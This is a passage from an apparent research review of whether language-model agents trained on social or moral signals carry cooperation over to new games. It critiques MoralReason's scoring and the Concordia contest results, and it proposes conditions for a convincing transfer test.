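Several contestants reported that their agents had done much better on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Since nobody had changed the model's weights, the teams had evidently fitted their code and prompts to the scenarios they could see. Gemma's limits also contributed, because it sometimes lost track of the task or produced irrelevant text. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what a current model could do, but the drop from public to hidden scenarios suggests that reporting only public results can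 overstate how well an agent will do in new situations.

The contest measures whether agents find and achieve mutual gains, which is close to the definition of cooperation used here. It doesn't measure whether they divide those gains fairly. For example, a successful strike moves money from the boss to the workers, and whether that is fair depends on what each was getting before.

### Training on moral dilemmas

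Of the six main studies in this section, only *MoralReason* trained a model on a social signal. It used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 119 dilemmas in which utilitarian, deontological and virtue ethics disagree about which of two actions is right. Claude Sonnet 4 supplied each theory's verdict. The model earned 3 points for picking the action that the chosen theory favours, and lost 1 point for picking the other and 3 for an unclear answer. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to a total of 2.

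The test used 50 further dilemmas, with a prompt that mentioned no theory. If $s_f$ is the model's rate of agreement with theory $f$, the reported score is

$$\tilde{s}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_g e^{s_g/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the three theories and $\tau$ controls how much the formula magnifies differences between them. Training on utilitarian verdicts raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964. Training on deontological verdicts raised that score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics, which the base model already favoured, brought no improvement.

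These gains look larger than the changes in behaviour behind them. Agreement rates can differ by at most 1, and the published scores are possible only if $\tau$ is below about 0.24. At $\tau = 0.2$, the utilitarian model would agree with utilitarian verdicts 85 percentage points more often than with deontological ones, but the deontological model would agree with deontological verdicts only about 18 points more often than with utilitarian ones. The reported scores are also the best that each model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological score peaked halfway through and then declined, so a developer who chose when to stop training without looking at the test would probably have got a lower score.

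The researchers criticise Tennant and colleagues' tests because the new games resembled the training game. Their own test is open to a milder version of this objection, since the 50 dilemmas come from the same dataset and use the same two-option format. The model also has no partner and can't lose anything, so choosing the utilitarian answer to a stranger's dilemma is quite different from giving up points to someone who might not return the favour.

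### What a convincing transfer test needs

A convincing test would compare a model trained on a known signal with the same model before that training. Otherwise, any cooperation might come from the model's earlier training. The new games should also differ from the training game in more than their numbers, and the model should not be able to recognise them from textbooks. *Corrupted by Reasoning* names the public goods game in its prompt to agents, so a model could draw on descriptions in its training data of how people play it.

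Models shouldn't be able to identify the cooperative option from its label either. Li and Shirado always made cooperation option A in their prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, and Han and colleagues always made it option B. A preference for one letter wouldn't explain why cooperation changed with reasoning or scale, but it could distort the overall cooperation rates. Shuffling the labels in every game would remove this problem with almost no effort.

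Tests of whether cooperation carries over should include partners that try to exploit the agent, and a partner that always defects is not enough. Piche and colleagues' test included a partner that learns to exploit, but none of the studies in this section does.

Fairness and effects on third parties need separate measures. Suppose a trained agent and its partner can choose one of three arrangements in a new game.

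| Arrangement | Agent | Partner | Outsider | Players' total | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | −15 | 20 | 5 |
| Y | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A test that records only the players' total payoff would give the highest score to an agent that raises that total at an outsider's expense. Counting everyone's payoff would rule out that agent, but it wouldn't distinguish an agent that learned fairness from one that learned to raise the total and keep most of it. That requires a measure of how the gains are divided, such as the lowest payoff.

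The next table compares the studies with these conditions.

| Study | Trained on a social signal | Unfamiliar situations | Hidden labels | Exploitative partners | Third parties | Separate measure of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* | No | New stories, standard games | No | Constant defectors | In two stories | No |
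| Li and Shirado | No | No | Partly | Free riders in mixed groups | In one game | Sharing in the dictator game |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Smith and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Some | Not scored separately | An LLM's ratings only |
| *MoralReason* | Yes | New dilemmas, same dataset | Partly | No | Described, with no payoffs | No |

The Concordia contest comes closest to testing whether cooperation carries over, but it did not include a trained model, and the one study that did gave the model no partners. Researchers could combine the two approaches by placing Piche and colleagues' reciprocal agents in Concordia's hidden scenarios, alongside untrained copies of the same model, and recording what each character gains or loses. They would need to repeat this with other models, since the same training broke down on Olmo3. They would also need evidence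 from real use, because even people's choices in economic games don't reliably predict what they do elsewhere.
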